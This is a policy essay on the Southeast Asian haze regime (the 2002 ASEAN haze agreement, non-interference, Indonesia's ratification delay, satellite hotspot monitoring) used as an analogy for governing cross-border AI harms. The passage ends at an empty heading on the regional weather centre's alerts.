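# Governing cross-border AI harms among states committed to non-interference: what the Southeast Asian haze regime shows

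## Non-interference, haze and the question for AI

Transboundary haze is smoke from land and forest fires that crosses a border in harmful amounts. In Southeast Asia most of it comes from Indonesia, and the neighbours it affects most are Singapore and Malaysia. Governments in the region have dealt with it since the 1990s through the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which five states founded in 1967 and which now has eleven members. Their main instrument is the 2002 ASEAN Agreement on Transboundary Haze Pollution (the haze agreement), a binding treaty without sanctions.

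The regime is relevant beyond air pollution because ASEAN members hold to non-interference, the norm that a state does not intervene in, or publicly judge, another member's internal affairs. A government whose people breathe a neighbour's smoke may ask, consult and offer help, but it has no accepted way to compel the neighbour to act. Artificial intelligence (AI) puts governments in a comparable position, since a system that a company builds or runs in one country can hurt people in another.

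### What non-interference forbids

The non-interference norm is older than the haze agreement. ASEAN's five founding members wrote it into a treaty signed in Bali in February 1976. Article 2 of the *1976 Treaty of Amity and Cooperation in Southeast Asia* (Centre for International Law, 1976) includes among its principles "non-interference in the internal affairs of one another" and the right of every state to exist free from outside interference, subversion or coercion. The members repeated both principles, with small changes, in the ASEAN charter three decades later (ASEAN, 2007). Their leaders recommitted themselves to the treaty's principles in a summit statement (ASEAN, 2025).

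Neither text defines "interference" or "internal affairs", so one has to infer what the norm rules out from the procedures around it and from how governments behave.

Sanctions are the clearest case. Under the 1976 treaty, the parties settle disputes by friendly negotiation. If that fails, a High Council of ministers may recommend mediation, inquiry or conciliation, but only if every party to the dispute agrees. The charter sends a serious breach to the ASEAN Summit of heads of state or government, where the accused government has a seat and consensus is the basic rule. The summit may choose another way of deciding when consensus fails, but the charter lists no penalty for it to impose. The drafters knowingly left penalties out. A group of elder statesmen had recommended expulsion in exceptional circumstances, but the draft that government appointees then wrote mentioned neither expulsion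 nor suspension, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported.

Haze disputes follow an even softer procedure. Under the ASEAN charter, a dispute about a particular ASEAN agreement follows that agreement's own procedure. Article 27 of the haze agreement, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2002 ASEAN Agreement on Transboundary Haze Pollution* (2002), requires the parties to settle any dispute "amicably by consultation or negotiation". International courts remain open in principle, because both the 1976 treaty and the ASEAN charter preserve the peaceful means that the United Nations Charter offers, but a court also needs the states' consent. Indonesia and Malaysia, for example, jointly agreed to have the International Court of Justice decide which of them owned two islands off Borneo, in a case that ended in 2002.

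Neither the 1976 treaty nor the charter mentions inspection. During the 2026 fires, Singapore offered Indonesia civilian support for firefighting and operational support for cloud-seeding (scattering particles in clouds to bring on rain), according to *Singapore to ratify Asean haze coordination centre agreement* (See, 2026). Indonesia declined the firefighting help in October, the Singaporean broadcaster CNA reported in *Singapore to push for stronger action against haze as 2027 ASEAN chair* (2026). Inspection is more intrusive than an offer of help, so a source state (the state where a harm starts) could surely refuse that too.

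The bar on public judgement is the weakest of these limits, because it rests on habit. *Haze crisis debate heats up ahead of ASEAN summit* (Lai, 2026) describes Indonesian officials and politicians quarrelling openly with their Malaysian and Singaporean counterparts in October 2026 over responsibility for the fires and the role of foreign corporate interests. So the norm does not keep politicians quiet in a bad year. But ASEAN has no standing court or inspectorate that could find a member in breach of the haze agreement.

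### The ASEAN Way

Non-interference is part of what diplomats and scholars call the ASEAN Way, in which members decide by consultation and consensus, prefer quiet diplomacy and keep their common institutions small. This approach allows for little more than encouragement, as the ASEAN summit of November 2026 illustrates. About three weeks after the public quarrel, Theresa Lazaro, foreign minister of the Philippines, which held the chair, told reporters that Indonesia had been very candid about what it had done to fight the fires. She added that the leaders had "encouraged" members to prioritise ratifying the agreement on a haze coordinating centre, a body meant to share information and arrange help. Both remarks appear in Interaksyon's *Indonesia president conveys apology to Singapore, Malaysia over wildfire haze* (2026).

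Scholars disagree about whether this is a weakness. *ASEAN's Adaptive Institutional Responses to Transboundary Haze Pollution* (Ryu and Lee, 2026) describes both sides. Critics point to the haze agreement's lack of enforcement and to Indonesia's long delay in ratifying it (formally agreeing to be bound by it). They argue that informality lets domestic palm oil and forestry interests override regional commitments. Defenders such as the political scientist Amitav Acharya answer that informal norms and dialogue have given very different governments, all protective of their sovereignty, a durable basis for cooperation.

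Ryu and Lee side with the defenders and go further, arguing that each stage of the haze regime was an optimal response to regional conditions. This claim is hard to test, since nobody can observe which governments would have joined a stricter treaty. It also concerns whether cooperation survived, which it can do for decades while the haze continues. Their comparison with other regions is more useful. The 1991 air quality agreement between Canada and the United States also lacks strict enforcement, yet it established long-term targets, regular reporting and joint monitoring. We therefore cannot judge how much a regime can do from its lack of sanctions alone.

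### How peat fires make haze

Peat is partly decayed plant matter that builds up over thousands of years in waterlogged ground. In the lowlands of Sumatra and of Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, it can be several metres deep. Wet peat hardly burns, but oil palm and pulpwood trees grow poorly in swamps, so companies and smallholders dig canals to drain the land, which dries the peat and makes it flammable. Fire is a cheap way to clear the vegetation before planting. Flames on the surface ignite the peat below, which smoulders at a low temperature and with little oxygen, sometimes for weeks. This incomplete burning produces a lot of smoke and fine particles. Because the fire spreads underground, crews often cannot put it out until heavy rain soaks the ground again.

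El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, shifts rainfall away from Indonesia and lengthens the dry season. From roughly June to September, winds blow mainly from the south across the equator and carry smoke from Sumatra and Kalimantan towards Singapore, Peninsular Malaysia and the Malaysian states on Borneo. The haze usually eases when the monsoon changes late in the year. The ASEAN Specialised Meteorological Centre (ASMC), the regional weather centre in Singapore, recorded such a change in its *Review of Regional Haze Situation for November 2025* (2025), with north-easterly and easterly winds setting in over most of the northern part of the region while wet weather persisted in the south.

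A strong El Niño contributed to the 2026 haze season. In June the Singapore Institute of International Affairs, a think tank, identified August and September as the period of greatest danger, according to CNA's *High risk of severe haze for rest of 2026 amid El Nino* (2026). Its chairman, Simon Tay, told Malaysia's national news agency, Bernama, that the weather was "a severe test" of cooperation and asked people to recognise Indonesia's effort, even if it was imperfect (*Southern ASEAN Haze Highlights Need For Stronger Firefighting Cooperation*). Bernama's *Transboundary Haze* records that by September the smoke had reached Malaysia, Singapore, Brunei and the Philippines, and Malaysia had an emergency in force in one division of Sarawak. Drought explains much of why some years are so much worse than others, but people drain the peat and light most of the fires.

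Indonesia is usually the source state and Singapore and Malaysia the affected states, but these roles overlap. CSIS's *Extinguishing a Point of Contention*, an overview from a Washington think tank, attributes most of the region's haze to peat fires in both Indonesia and Malaysia, and describes a separate haze on the mainland from farm burning in Thailand, Laos and Myanmar. Indonesians also breathe the smoke first. Ryu and Lee cite World Bank figures for the 2019 fires, when more than 900,000 people had respiratory problems and Indonesia lost about $5.2 billion, or 0.5% of its GDP. This domestic harm matters because a regime without compulsion depends on the source state having its own reasons to act.

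### The no-harm principle

Non-interference is in tension with the no-harm principle in international law, which requires a state to take care that activity on its territory does not seriously damage other states. In the classic case, which also concerned air pollution, a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, sent sulphur dioxide into the American state of Washington, where it injured crops and trees. Canada and the United States agreed to submit the dispute to an arbitral tribunal. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state has the right to use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, provided that the injury is serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. It had already awarded damages, and it now ordered controls on the smelter's emissions.

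In 1972 the governments at the United Nations environment conference in Stockholm stated the idea in general terms in Principle 21 of their declaration. Under it, states have the sovereign right to exploit their own resources and the responsibility to ensure that activities within their jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states. ASEAN's members copied both into one sentence of the haze agreement, the first principle in Article 3 (reprinted in ASEAN, 2022). It begins with "the sovereign right to exploit their own resources", followed by the responsibility, which also covers harm to human health.

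In principle, the duty to prevent cross-border harm need not conflict with non-interference, since smoke over Kuala Lumpur is hardly an internal affair of Indonesia. The conflict arises when an affected state tries to invoke the duty. Because the duty is one of care, the affected state has to show that the source state did too little, for example by licensing plantations on deep peat or failing to police burning. That conduct happens inside the source state, and non-interference discourages other states from judging it. A severe drought makes the case harder still, because the source state can reply that it took reasonable care in an exceptional year. The Trail tribunal could examine such questions because Canada had consented to the arbitration.

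Indonesian President Prabowo Subianto's response in November 2026 fits this pattern. Interaksyon reports that at the ASEAN meeting he apologised to Singapore and Malaysia for any impact the fires may have had on their people, and promised further action against companies linked to the fires. Such an apology is unusual for a head of government, but he expressed regret without conceding any breach of duty.

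ASEAN built the regime slowly. *Reflecting on Southeast Asia's transboundary haze response history* (Sok, Peteru and colleagues, 2024) traces it from a 1995 cooperation plan on transboundary pollution, through the Regional Haze Action Plan of 1997, to the haze agreement of 2002. Indonesia completed its ratification only in 2014–15. In 2025 ASEAN's environment ministers welcomed the signing by every member of a further agreement, which sets up the haze coordinating centre in Indonesia. That agreement needs six ratifications and was still not in force in mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *ASEAN Leaders Discuss Business Activity Linked to Fire-Related Haze* (2026). By then Indonesia had been through its most intense fires in 11 years.

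### The question for AI

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm or comes close to it. If criminals in one country use a chatbot to defraud pensioners in another, that is an AI incident in which the first country is the source state and the second is the affected state. A safety commitment is a promise by a state or company to test, limit, monitor or disclose an AI system's risks, such as a developer's pledge to check a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. The closest equivalent in the haze regime is the promise not to burn. The haze agreement defines a "zero burning policy" in a way that may still allow some forms of controlled burning, so the exact terms of a promise matter in both fields.

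Southeast Asian governments have so far handled AI through soft law, meaning guidelines and declarations that create no legal duty. Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules*, an opinion article by Kyle Dane Ballogan, attributes this to consensus and non-interference, under which ASEAN cannot impose obligations on its members unless they accept them by treaty, as they did for haze. Ballogan wants a binding AI agreement. The haze agreement is an awkward precedent because, although it is binding, a government that thinks another has broken it can do little more than consult.

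The difficulty would also extend beyond ASEAN, because many of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese. The United States and China have both joined the 1976 treaty, which its members later opened to states outside the region, and so have accepted non-interference as a principle of their dealings with Southeast Asia. Even without the treaty, no government in the region could force either country to open an AI company to inspection.

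Over three decades of haze, Southeast Asian governments have tried nearly everything short of compelling one another, from sharing satellite data to passing national laws aimed at foreign companies. What can states achieve on cross-border AI harm if none may compel another?

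## What the haze treaty requires and why ratification took so long

Ten governments signed the haze agreement, which has 32 articles and an annex, in Kuala Lumpur on 10 June 2002. It requires a state where haze originates to monitor its fires, act against them at once, pass laws to prevent them and answer a neighbour's requests for information. But the drafters worded most of these duties so loosely that a breach is hard to prove, and they gave the other parties few ways to respond to one. Even so, Indonesia took more than twelve years to ratify the agreement.

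### The duties, article by article

ASEAN's published text of the treaty defines haze pollution as smoke from land or forest fires that endangers health or harms ecosystems or property. The haze is transboundary when it starts at least partly in one member state and travels into another. Neither definition sets a threshold, such as a particle concentration or an air quality index reading, so nobody can measure whether a state has complied. A fire counts as controlled burning only if national rules govern it and it does not lead to a fire outbreak or transboundary haze, so a farmer learns whether a burn qualifies only after seeing where the smoke went.

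The principles in Article 3 include no-harm and precaution. Under the precautionary principle, the states concerned must act where haze threatens serious or irreversible damage, even without full scientific certainty. A government that licensed new canals through deep peat after forecasters had warned of a strong El Niño would probably go against both. But the parties agreed only to be guided by these principles in carrying out the agreement, so an affected state would do better to base its complaint on one of the later articles and cite the principles in support.

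Article 4(2) is probably the most useful provision for an affected state. It requires a state where haze originates to respond promptly when a state that is or may be affected asks for relevant information or consultations. Silence would be a breach, as would a reply that arrived after rain had put out the fires. An unhelpful reply is harder to challenge, because the article sets no deadline in days and does not specify which information is relevant. For example, a neighbour might ask for maps of concessions (land that a government licenses to companies) and receive rainfall data instead.

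Malaysia's experience suggests that a right to ask for information may yield little. In November 2023, more than eight years after Article 4(2) became binding on Indonesia, Malaysia's environment ministry told parliament that it would not pursue a law against transboundary haze. It cited difficulty in obtaining the information that prosecutors would need, as Azhar and Ananthalakshmi reported in *Malaysia drops plans for proposed transboundary haze pollution bill*. A day later the ministry said it was "not closing the door" on such a law, according to SAYS's *Environment Ministry Makes A U-Turn On Cross-Border Air Pollution Law*.

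Article 7 imposes the firmest duty. Each state must monitor all its fire-prone areas and all its land and forest fires, and must start immediate action to control or extinguish any fire. A government that knew of a large peat fire and sent nobody for a week would be in breach. But because the duty is only to start, a government that sent one crew to a fire that needed twenty could claim to have complied. Each state's own authorities also decide which areas count as fire-prone, and its monitoring centre follows national procedures. Article 8 requires the national centres to send their data to the haze coordinating centre at agreed intervals. If a government stopped sending data, its neighbours would soon notice, since satellites show them many of the same fires, but they could not make it resume.

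Article 9 requires each state to take preventive measures, including laws and programmes to promote a zero burning policy, stronger local firefighting, public education, and steps to control open burning and stop people from clearing land with fire. A state with no such law would plainly be in breach, but Indonesia's 2009 environmental law banned clearing land by fire, with an exception for small traditional plots. A dispute with Indonesia would therefore be about enforcement, where general international law helps the affected state. In a 2010 judgment on pulp mills along the river between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice held that a duty to prevent pollution includes some vigilance in enforcing the rules, against private operators as well as public ones. By that standard, a ban that officials rarely enforced would not satisfy Article 9. The affected state would still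 have to prove the poor enforcement, and the source state would hold most of the evidence.

Articles 10 and 11 require plans, equipment, staff and money for emergencies, again without specifying amounts. Under Article 12, foreign crews and aircraft may work in a state's territory only with its consent, and under Article 13 that state directs them. A state that receives an offer of help must decide promptly and notify the government that made it. The agreement therefore allowed Indonesia to decline Singapore's firefighting help in October 2026, and only a failure to reply would have been a breach. An affected state that sent aircraft over the fires uninvited would breach the agreement, however severe the smoke.

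An affected state that is confident a breach has occurred can use Article 27, the disputes clause, which covers disagreements about compliance but provides only for consultation and negotiation. There is no time limit, no mediator and no next step if the talks fail. The state can also turn to the Conference of the Parties, a yearly meeting mostly of environment ministers. Under Article 18, one party can call an extraordinary meeting if a second supports it, so Singapore and Malaysia together could put Indonesia's conduct on the agenda without Indonesia's consent, which is the most that affected states can do alone under the agreement. The conference has a broad mandate to take whatever action effective implementation requires, but it needs consensus to adopt a protocol or an amendment, and a state must separately accept an amendment before it takes effect. For regular information, the conference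 relies on reports that governments write about themselves under Article 25.

### What the drafters left out

The agreement does not commit any state to reduce its burned area, smoke or peat drainage by a set amount or by a set date. A smoke target would have been awkward because a government could miss it through drought alone, but a target for the peat itself was feasible. Indonesia adopted one domestically in 2014, in a regulation that treated cultivated peat as damaged once the water table fell more than 40 centimetres below the surface. Governments could have written a similar limit into the treaty and checked it by measuring water levels in simple wells.

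The parties could also have set standards later, since Article 21 allows them to adopt protocols for that purpose. The 1979 convention on long-range air pollution, which covers Europe and North America, gained numerical targets this way. It began as a general framework, and in 1985 a group of its members agreed to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent. Ryu and Lee credit that convention's success to its growing precision, systematic monitoring and well-developed legal framework. ASEAN's haze portal describes the committees, procedures and fund that grew out of the haze agreement but lists no protocol.

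The agreement also gives no one the right to inspect a burned concession or audit the data that a national monitoring centre submits. It gives no court or tribunal a role and sets no penalty for a breach, not even the loss of a vote. Other environmental treaties provide for responses stronger than discussion but milder than a penalty. Under the Montreal Protocol on substances that deplete the ozone layer, a standing committee of ten parties examines possible breaches and recommends assistance, a caution or, rarely, a suspension of privileges. The haze agreement created no such committee, although its Conference of the Parties could use its power to set up subsidiary bodies to create one.

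Although the treaty does not address liability, a state that breaks an international obligation must still make reparation under the general law of state responsibility. The affected states lack an agreed way to value the damage, a rule on who pays when several thousand fires contribute to one cloud, and a forum to hear the claim. In *The Assessment of the ASEAN Agreement on Transboundary Haze Pollution*, Kittijarot examines such claims and argues that reliance on consultation and consensus makes the agreement ineffective.

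Article 20 created a haze fund, and the parties' contributions to it are also voluntary. In September 2026 Malaysia proposed a "Sustainable Haze Fund" as a long-term source of finance, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia calls for science‑based co-operation and long‑term ASEAN funding* (2026). The proposal suggests that Malaysia did not consider the existing fund adequate.

Ong and Mahmood (2026), in *ASEAN has the tools to tackle the haze crisis*, argue that despite these gaps, the region needs no new treaty to end the haze. The treaty's text partly supports this view, since the parties could add targets by protocol and create a compliance committee by decision of the conference. But these tools have been available since 2003, and the parties would have to agree to use them. A source state that did not want a binding target in 2002 could still withhold its consent.

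### How six ratifications brought the treaty into force

A ratification counts only once the government deposits a document recording it, in this case with ASEAN's Secretary-General. The table lists the dates from ASEAN's haze portal in order of deposit. It covers the ten members at the time and leaves out Timor-Leste, which joined ASEAN only in 2025.

| State | Ratified or approved | Deposited |
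|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 13 January 2003 | 14 January 2003 |
| Malaysia | 3 December 2002 | 18 February 2003 |
| Myanmar | 5 March 2003 | 17 March 2003 |
| Brunei | 27 February 2003 | 23 April 2003 |
| Viet Nam | 24 March 2003 | 29 May 2003 |
| Thailand | 10 September 2003 | 26 September 2003 |
| Laos | 19 December 2004 | 13 July 2005 |
| Cambodia | 24 April 2006 | 9 November 2006 |
| Philippines | 1 February 2010 | 4 March 2010 |
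| Indonesia | 14 October 2014 | 20 January 2015 |

Under Article 29, the agreement came into force on the sixtieth day after the sixth deposit. Thailand made that deposit on 26 September 2003, so the agreement came into force on 25 November. ASEAN's own legal register confirms this date, but some sources give another. ECOLEX's *ASEAN Agreement on Transboundary Haze Pollution*, an entry in a database of environmental law, has 10 November, apparently because the compilers counted from Thailand's ratification instead of its deposit. The register differs from the portal by four days on Myanmar's and the Philippines' deposits, but neither difference affects the date of entry into force.

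The treaty could enter into force once any six members had ratified it, and Indonesia did not have to be one of them. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had a stricter rule, requiring ratification by 55 states that included industrialised countries with at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions. A similar rule for haze would have ensured that the treaty covered most of the smoke from the start, but it would also have let Indonesia block the treaty. The six-member rule let the others set up the conference and the fund in the hope that Indonesia would join them. Indonesia did not join for more than eleven years, and during that time the agreement mainly bound countries that suffered from the smoke or were barely affected by the fires in Indonesia.

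### Why Indonesia took until 2014–15

Indonesia's government could not ratify the haze agreement alone, because a 2000 law on treaties requires an act of parliament for environmental agreements. The president can approve many other treaties by regulation. The haze agreement also allows no reservations (declarations by which a state exempts itself from part of a treaty), so legislators had to accept or reject the whole text, and in 2008 they rejected it.

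Their stated objections were that Indonesia already had its own laws against burning and that the treaty would mainly expose the country to complaints from richer neighbours. They wanted those neighbours to do something in return, above all about the illegally cut Indonesian timber that traders moved through Malaysia and Singapore. They also pointed out that Malaysian and Singaporean companies owned or financed some of the plantations where fires burned, while the agreement placed no specific duty on a company's home state. That complaint was fair, because the treaty assigns duties according to where the fire is, regardless of who profits from the land.

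Decentralisation made the promise harder to keep. Under laws that took effect in 2001, Indonesia's national government transferred many powers to several hundred districts, whose elected heads came to issue plantation permits and had good financial and political reasons to issue many. The environment ministry, which had negotiated the haze agreement, had few staff in the provinces and little authority over these officials. International law does not accept a country's internal division of powers as an excuse for breaking a treaty, so by ratifying, the national government would have taken responsibility for local decisions it did not control.

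Plantation and pulpwood companies benefited from this arrangement, and several large groups had former officials on their boards. They probably preferred parliament to leave the treaty alone. Their influence on the 2008 vote is only inferred, though, and the inference is weak because a treaty without penalties threatened them only indirectly. The Philippines had no comparable industry to protect, yet it took almost eight years to ratify. Some of the delay therefore arose because the treaty offered legislators no benefit and set no deadline, which would slow any agreement.

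The politics of ratification changed in June 2013, when smoke from Sumatra pushed Singapore's Pollutant Standards Index (PSI), on which readings above 100 are unhealthy, to 401, then a record. Malaysia declared an emergency in two districts of Johor. Indonesia's president, Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono, apologised to both countries, and in July his government told its neighbours that it would seek ratification. Parliament approved the agreement in September 2014, at the end of its term, and the ratification law dates from 14 October, six days before Yudhoyono left office. His successor's government deposited the instrument of ratification. At the ceremony an Indonesian official thanked the other members for their "support and encouragement", according to the ASEAN Secretariat's *Indonesia Deposits Instrument of Ratification of the ASEAN Agreement* (2015).

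In 2014, Indonesia's parliament accepted the same text it had rejected in 2008, with no new clause on timber and no new duty for the home states of companies. This suggests that the demands on neighbours were more a bargaining position than a fixed condition, and that legislators dropped them when staying out became embarrassing. Singapore's parliament had also passed its own law against haze-causing companies in August 2014, so staying outside the treaty no longer prevented legal action over haze. It is unclear whether that law influenced the vote in Jakarta six weeks later.

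The treaty's weakness helps to explain both why Indonesia took so long to ratify it and why it eventually did. The agreement offered no money or guaranteed help, so legislators had little reason to join, but joining also carried little risk because nobody could penalise Indonesia under it. The Star, in *A historic step to tackle haze*, welcomed full ratification in September 2015, during another severe fire season. Heilmann, in *After Indonesia’s Ratification*, expected no immediate change because he considered the agreement's mechanisms too weak.

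### What the neighbours could do in the meantime

The agreement took effect for Indonesia only on 21 March 2015. Until then Singapore and Malaysia had a treaty with a growing number of their neighbours, but not with Indonesia, whose cooperation they most needed. Indonesia did not yet have to answer them under Article 4(2), provide data under Article 8 or consult them under Article 27. As a signatory it had at most the general duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decided whether to ratify.

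The neighbours kept their rights under general international law, including the no-harm principle, but had no court in which to enforce them without Indonesia's agreement. Neither they nor Indonesia had accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

Indonesia's neighbours could still talk to it and offer help, and it often accepted both. It attended regional haze meetings throughout, and in 2006 the five governments most concerned with fires in the south of the region (Brunei, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand) formed a ministerial committee that did not depend on ratification. Singapore later worked with officials in Jambi, a province of Sumatra, on training and fire prevention, and Malaysia made a similar arrangement with neighbouring Riau. These projects reached the districts that issued the permits, which the treaty could not do directly, but they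 were small and lasted only as long as both sides wanted them.

Indonesia's ratification added less than one might expect after such a long argument over it. After March 2015, an affected state could cite a specific article when it asked for information and could complain of a breach in a meeting that Indonesia attended as a party, but it still could not obtain a ruling.

### The haze coordinating centre

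The members have also been slow to open the treaty's coordinating centre. Article 5 of the 2002 text states that the centre "is hereby established", but more than twenty-four years later it had not begun work. The ASEAN Secretariat has acted as an interim centre instead, and in August 2026 Malaysia welcomed its help with sharing information and preparing for fires, according to The Vibes' *Malaysia urges ASEAN to tighten action against haze* (2026).

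A permanent centre needed a host, staff, a budget and the legal capacity to sign contracts, so the members decided to write another agreement to provide them. The Conference of the Parties endorsed Indonesia's offer to host in October 2015, and the governments signed the founding agreement nearly ten years later, on 27 May 2025. Like the haze agreement, it requires six states to deposit their ratifications before it can enter into force (ASEAN, 2025).

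States were slow to deposit their ratifications for the ASEAN haze centre. According to Antara News' *Indonesia to push for ASEAN haze center ratification at summit* (2026), Indonesia's foreign ministry said on 4 November 2026 that only Viet Nam had done so. Indonesia, which hosts the centre, therefore had not. Ina Krisnamurthi, the official in charge of ASEAN affairs, said that the centre's secretariat existed in Jakarta but could not start operating. She called the centre a "game-changer" and said that Indonesia would press for ratification at the coming summit.

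Malaysia signed its instrument the next day, and the ASEAN Secretariat marked it as received on 14 November, according to EconoTimes. See reported that Singapore's environment minister, Grace Fu, told parliament on 3 November that Singapore would submit its instrument "in the next few days", but no confirmation had appeared two weeks later. On 17 November ASEAN's legal register still listed the agreement as not in force. Two of the six deposits needed had been confirmed, and Singapore's would have made three if it had kept to its plan. Even if the sixth had arrived that day, the agreement could not have taken effect before mid-January 2027, long after the fires.

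The haze agreement came into force about seventeen and a half months after signature. By mid-November 2026, the centre's agreement had reached the same age with at least half of the required deposits still missing. Indonesian plantation interests cannot explain this, because the states affected by the haze have delayed too. Singapore was the first to deposit in 2003, but this time it waited until smoke at home had reached "very unhealthy" levels before announcing a date. More likely, governments treat haze as urgent during a bad season and neglect the paperwork in a wet one.

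The centre would also change less than its supporters hope. Its functions closely follow the annex to the 2002 agreement. It would collect data from the national monitoring centres, keep lists of experts, equipment and donors, and pass on requests for help. National authorities would still act first, and the centre would still wait for a state to ask. Article 19 requires it to keep a member's documents and data confidential unless that member authorises disclosure in writing, so it could not publish an Indonesian list of burning concessions at Singapore's request. Members would again handle disputes through consultation or negotiation. A working centre might well get foreign crews and aircraft to a fire faster once a government wanted them, but it could not have overridden Indonesia's refusal in October 2026.

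### Can non-interference shield cross-border pollution?

If amending the treaty is unrealistic, an affected state might try to reinterpret the non-interference norm behind it by arguing that cross-border smoke is not one of the "internal affairs" that the ASEAN charter protects.

In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's world court, advised that whether a matter lies solely within a state's jurisdiction is a relative question that depends on the development of international relations. A state that was free to act as it chose in some field can limit that freedom by making promises to other states. Indonesia did this in 2015, when it joined the haze agreement and accepted duties to prevent, monitor and fight fires on its own land. A neighbour that asks whether Indonesia has performed those duties is therefore asking about a promise made to that neighbour.

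The rest of the charter supports this reading. Its purposes include an effective response to transboundary challenges, and its principles include respect for international law and closer consultation on matters that seriously affect the common interest. Article 2(2)(k) also requires members to abstain from any policy or activity, "including the use of its territory", that threatens another member's sovereignty, territorial integrity or political and economic stability. The customary rules on treaties require a phrase to be read in its context, in light of the treaty's purpose and together with other applicable law. The International Court of Justice applied the core of these rules to Indonesia in its dispute with Malaysia over the two islands off Borneo, although Indonesia had not joined the convention that codifies them.

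General international law also defines intervention more narrowly than ASEAN diplomats tend to. In its 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that prohibited intervention involves coercion and concerns matters that a state may decide freely. By this definition, a request for concession maps or a public statement that Indonesia has enforced its laws badly would not be intervention.

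Article 2(2)(k) is probably the weakest clause for an affected state to rely on, though it looks like the best. Its language suits subversion and armed groups better than pollution, and a state does not obviously "participate" in fires that companies and farmers light against its laws. The affected state would have to show that officials licensed or tolerated the burning, and that the smoke threatened economic stability as well as health. It would not have to show either under the haze agreement, whose duties already concern fires and their prevention.

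Indonesia's conduct supports a modest version of the claim. It discusses haze at ASEAN meetings, its president has apologised for it, and in October 2026 its foreign minister agreed with Singapore's to set up a joint task force on business responsibilities, as Antara News reports. A government that regarded the fires as purely internal would have done none of this. But Indonesia has not accepted that outsiders may judge how it licenses land and polices burning, and long practice among ASEAN governments supports its position. That practice matters legally as well as politically, because how parties apply a treaty is evidence of what they agreed.

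The harder problem is who would decide. A member can ask the ASEAN Secretariat to interpret the charter, but officials who work for all the members are unlikely to rule against one of them on so sensitive a point. The dispute protocol that ASEAN (2010) adopted in Hanoi offers more. It covers disputes about the charter but generally not disputes under agreements that have their own procedure, as the haze agreement does, so an affected state would have a reason to frame its complaint as one about the charter. It would still need the source state's consent to start an arbitration. If the source state refused, the question would go to the ASEAN foreign ministers, who include that state's own minister and decide by consensus.

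The reinterpretation is therefore sound but limited. It gives an affected state a good answer to a neighbour that calls its questions or criticism interference, and it would help to defend a national law aimed at companies. But it does not remove the consent rule in Article 12 or add a step to Article 27. The parties wrote both articles in plain terms that would bind them whatever "internal affairs" meant.

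## Monitoring the smoke and identifying the companies behind the fires

To challenge its neighbour's enforcement or act against a company itself, an affected state needs evidence linking the smoke over its cities to a particular fire, and that fire to whoever is responsible. Anyone can get the early part of this evidence from satellites, but the rest is in government offices and burned fields inside the source state. The table sets out each step, including the role of ASMC, the regional weather centre in Singapore.

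| Step | Who holds the evidence | Main weakness | Source state's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotspot | Foreign satellite agencies and ASMC | Cloud, cool peat fires, false alarms | Not needed |
| Smoke and wind modelling | ASMC and national weather services | Poor at separating neighbouring fires | Not needed |
| Alert level | ASMC and the ASEAN Secretariat | Covers a region, not a company | Needed only before foreign crews can respond |
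| Concession map | Ministries, districts and companies in the source state | Secret, outdated or incomplete | Needed for current official maps |
| Proof of who lit or allowed the fire | Police and inspectors in the source state | Fires spread and destroy evidence | Needed |

### Detecting fires from orbit

Burning land gives off extra mid-infrared radiation, which satellite sensors can measure. Software compares each unusually warm pixel with fixed thresholds and with the pixels around it, and flags as hotspots those that stand out, according to ASMC's *Hotspots*. For its official counts, ASMC uses NOAA-20, a US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) satellite that passes over the region once by day and once by night. The pixels are 375 or 750 metres across, depending on the product, so a single hotspot shows only that something was hot within an area of roughly 14 or 56 hectares.

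Lim (2026), in *Harnessing Satellite and Geospatial Data for Fire and Haze Monitoring*, compares NOAA-20 with Japanese and South Korean satellites that hold a fixed position above the equator. The fixed-position satellites produce images far more often, which helps when cloud hides the ground during a NOAA-20 pass, but they miss smaller fires because their resolution is coarser.

The number of hotspots can differ from the number of fires, because one large fire can fill several pixels and several small ones can share a pixel. Gas flares, power plants and solar panels also cause false alarms. NOAA's software therefore gives each hotspot a confidence score from 0 to 100 per cent. ASMC compares hotspots with sharper images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, then sorts the scores into high, moderate and low. It publishes all three groups but reports only the high-confidence counts to ASEAN's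 haze meetings.

This choice can change the apparent scale of a fire season. On 10 October 2023, Indonesia's weather agency recorded 142 high-confidence hotspots and 2,901 medium-confidence ones, according to Mongabay's *Calls for crackdown intensify as fire crisis heats up across Indonesia* (2023). Smoke can resolve some of the doubtful cases, because a hotspot at the tip of a smoke plume is almost certainly an active fire, as ASMC's *Most frequently asked questions* explains.

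Missed fires are harder to correct for than false alarms. Cloud blocks the sensor, forest canopy can hide a fire beneath it, and a short fire may start and end between two satellite passes. On 29 August 2026, ASMC detected 1,211 hotspots in the southern part of the region, 1,180 of them in Kalimantan, but a Malaysian official said cloud had prevented a full assessment (The Star, *Haze*, 2026). A drop in the daily count may therefore mean that crews put fires out or that the sky clouded over. ARSET (2026), NASA's training programme for satellite data users, advises checking the images from the same pass to tell which happened.

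The most serious gap is smouldering peat, which produces much of the smoke but is often too cool to stand out from warm ground. *Assessing space-based smoldering peatland in the tropics with atmospheric products* (Sofan, Chulafak and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes accepting low-confidence pixels instead of the high-confidence ones that analysts normally use for flames. ASEAN's meetings use the high-confidence pixels, so their official counts probably understate peat fires. The problem also appears on the ground. After one outbreak on Sumatra, an Indonesian minister said that some areas reported "no remaining fire site, but haze remains", according to the Indonesian Cabinet Secretariat's *Gov't Committed to Containing Forest, Land Fires Across the Country*.

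### The regional weather centre and its alerts

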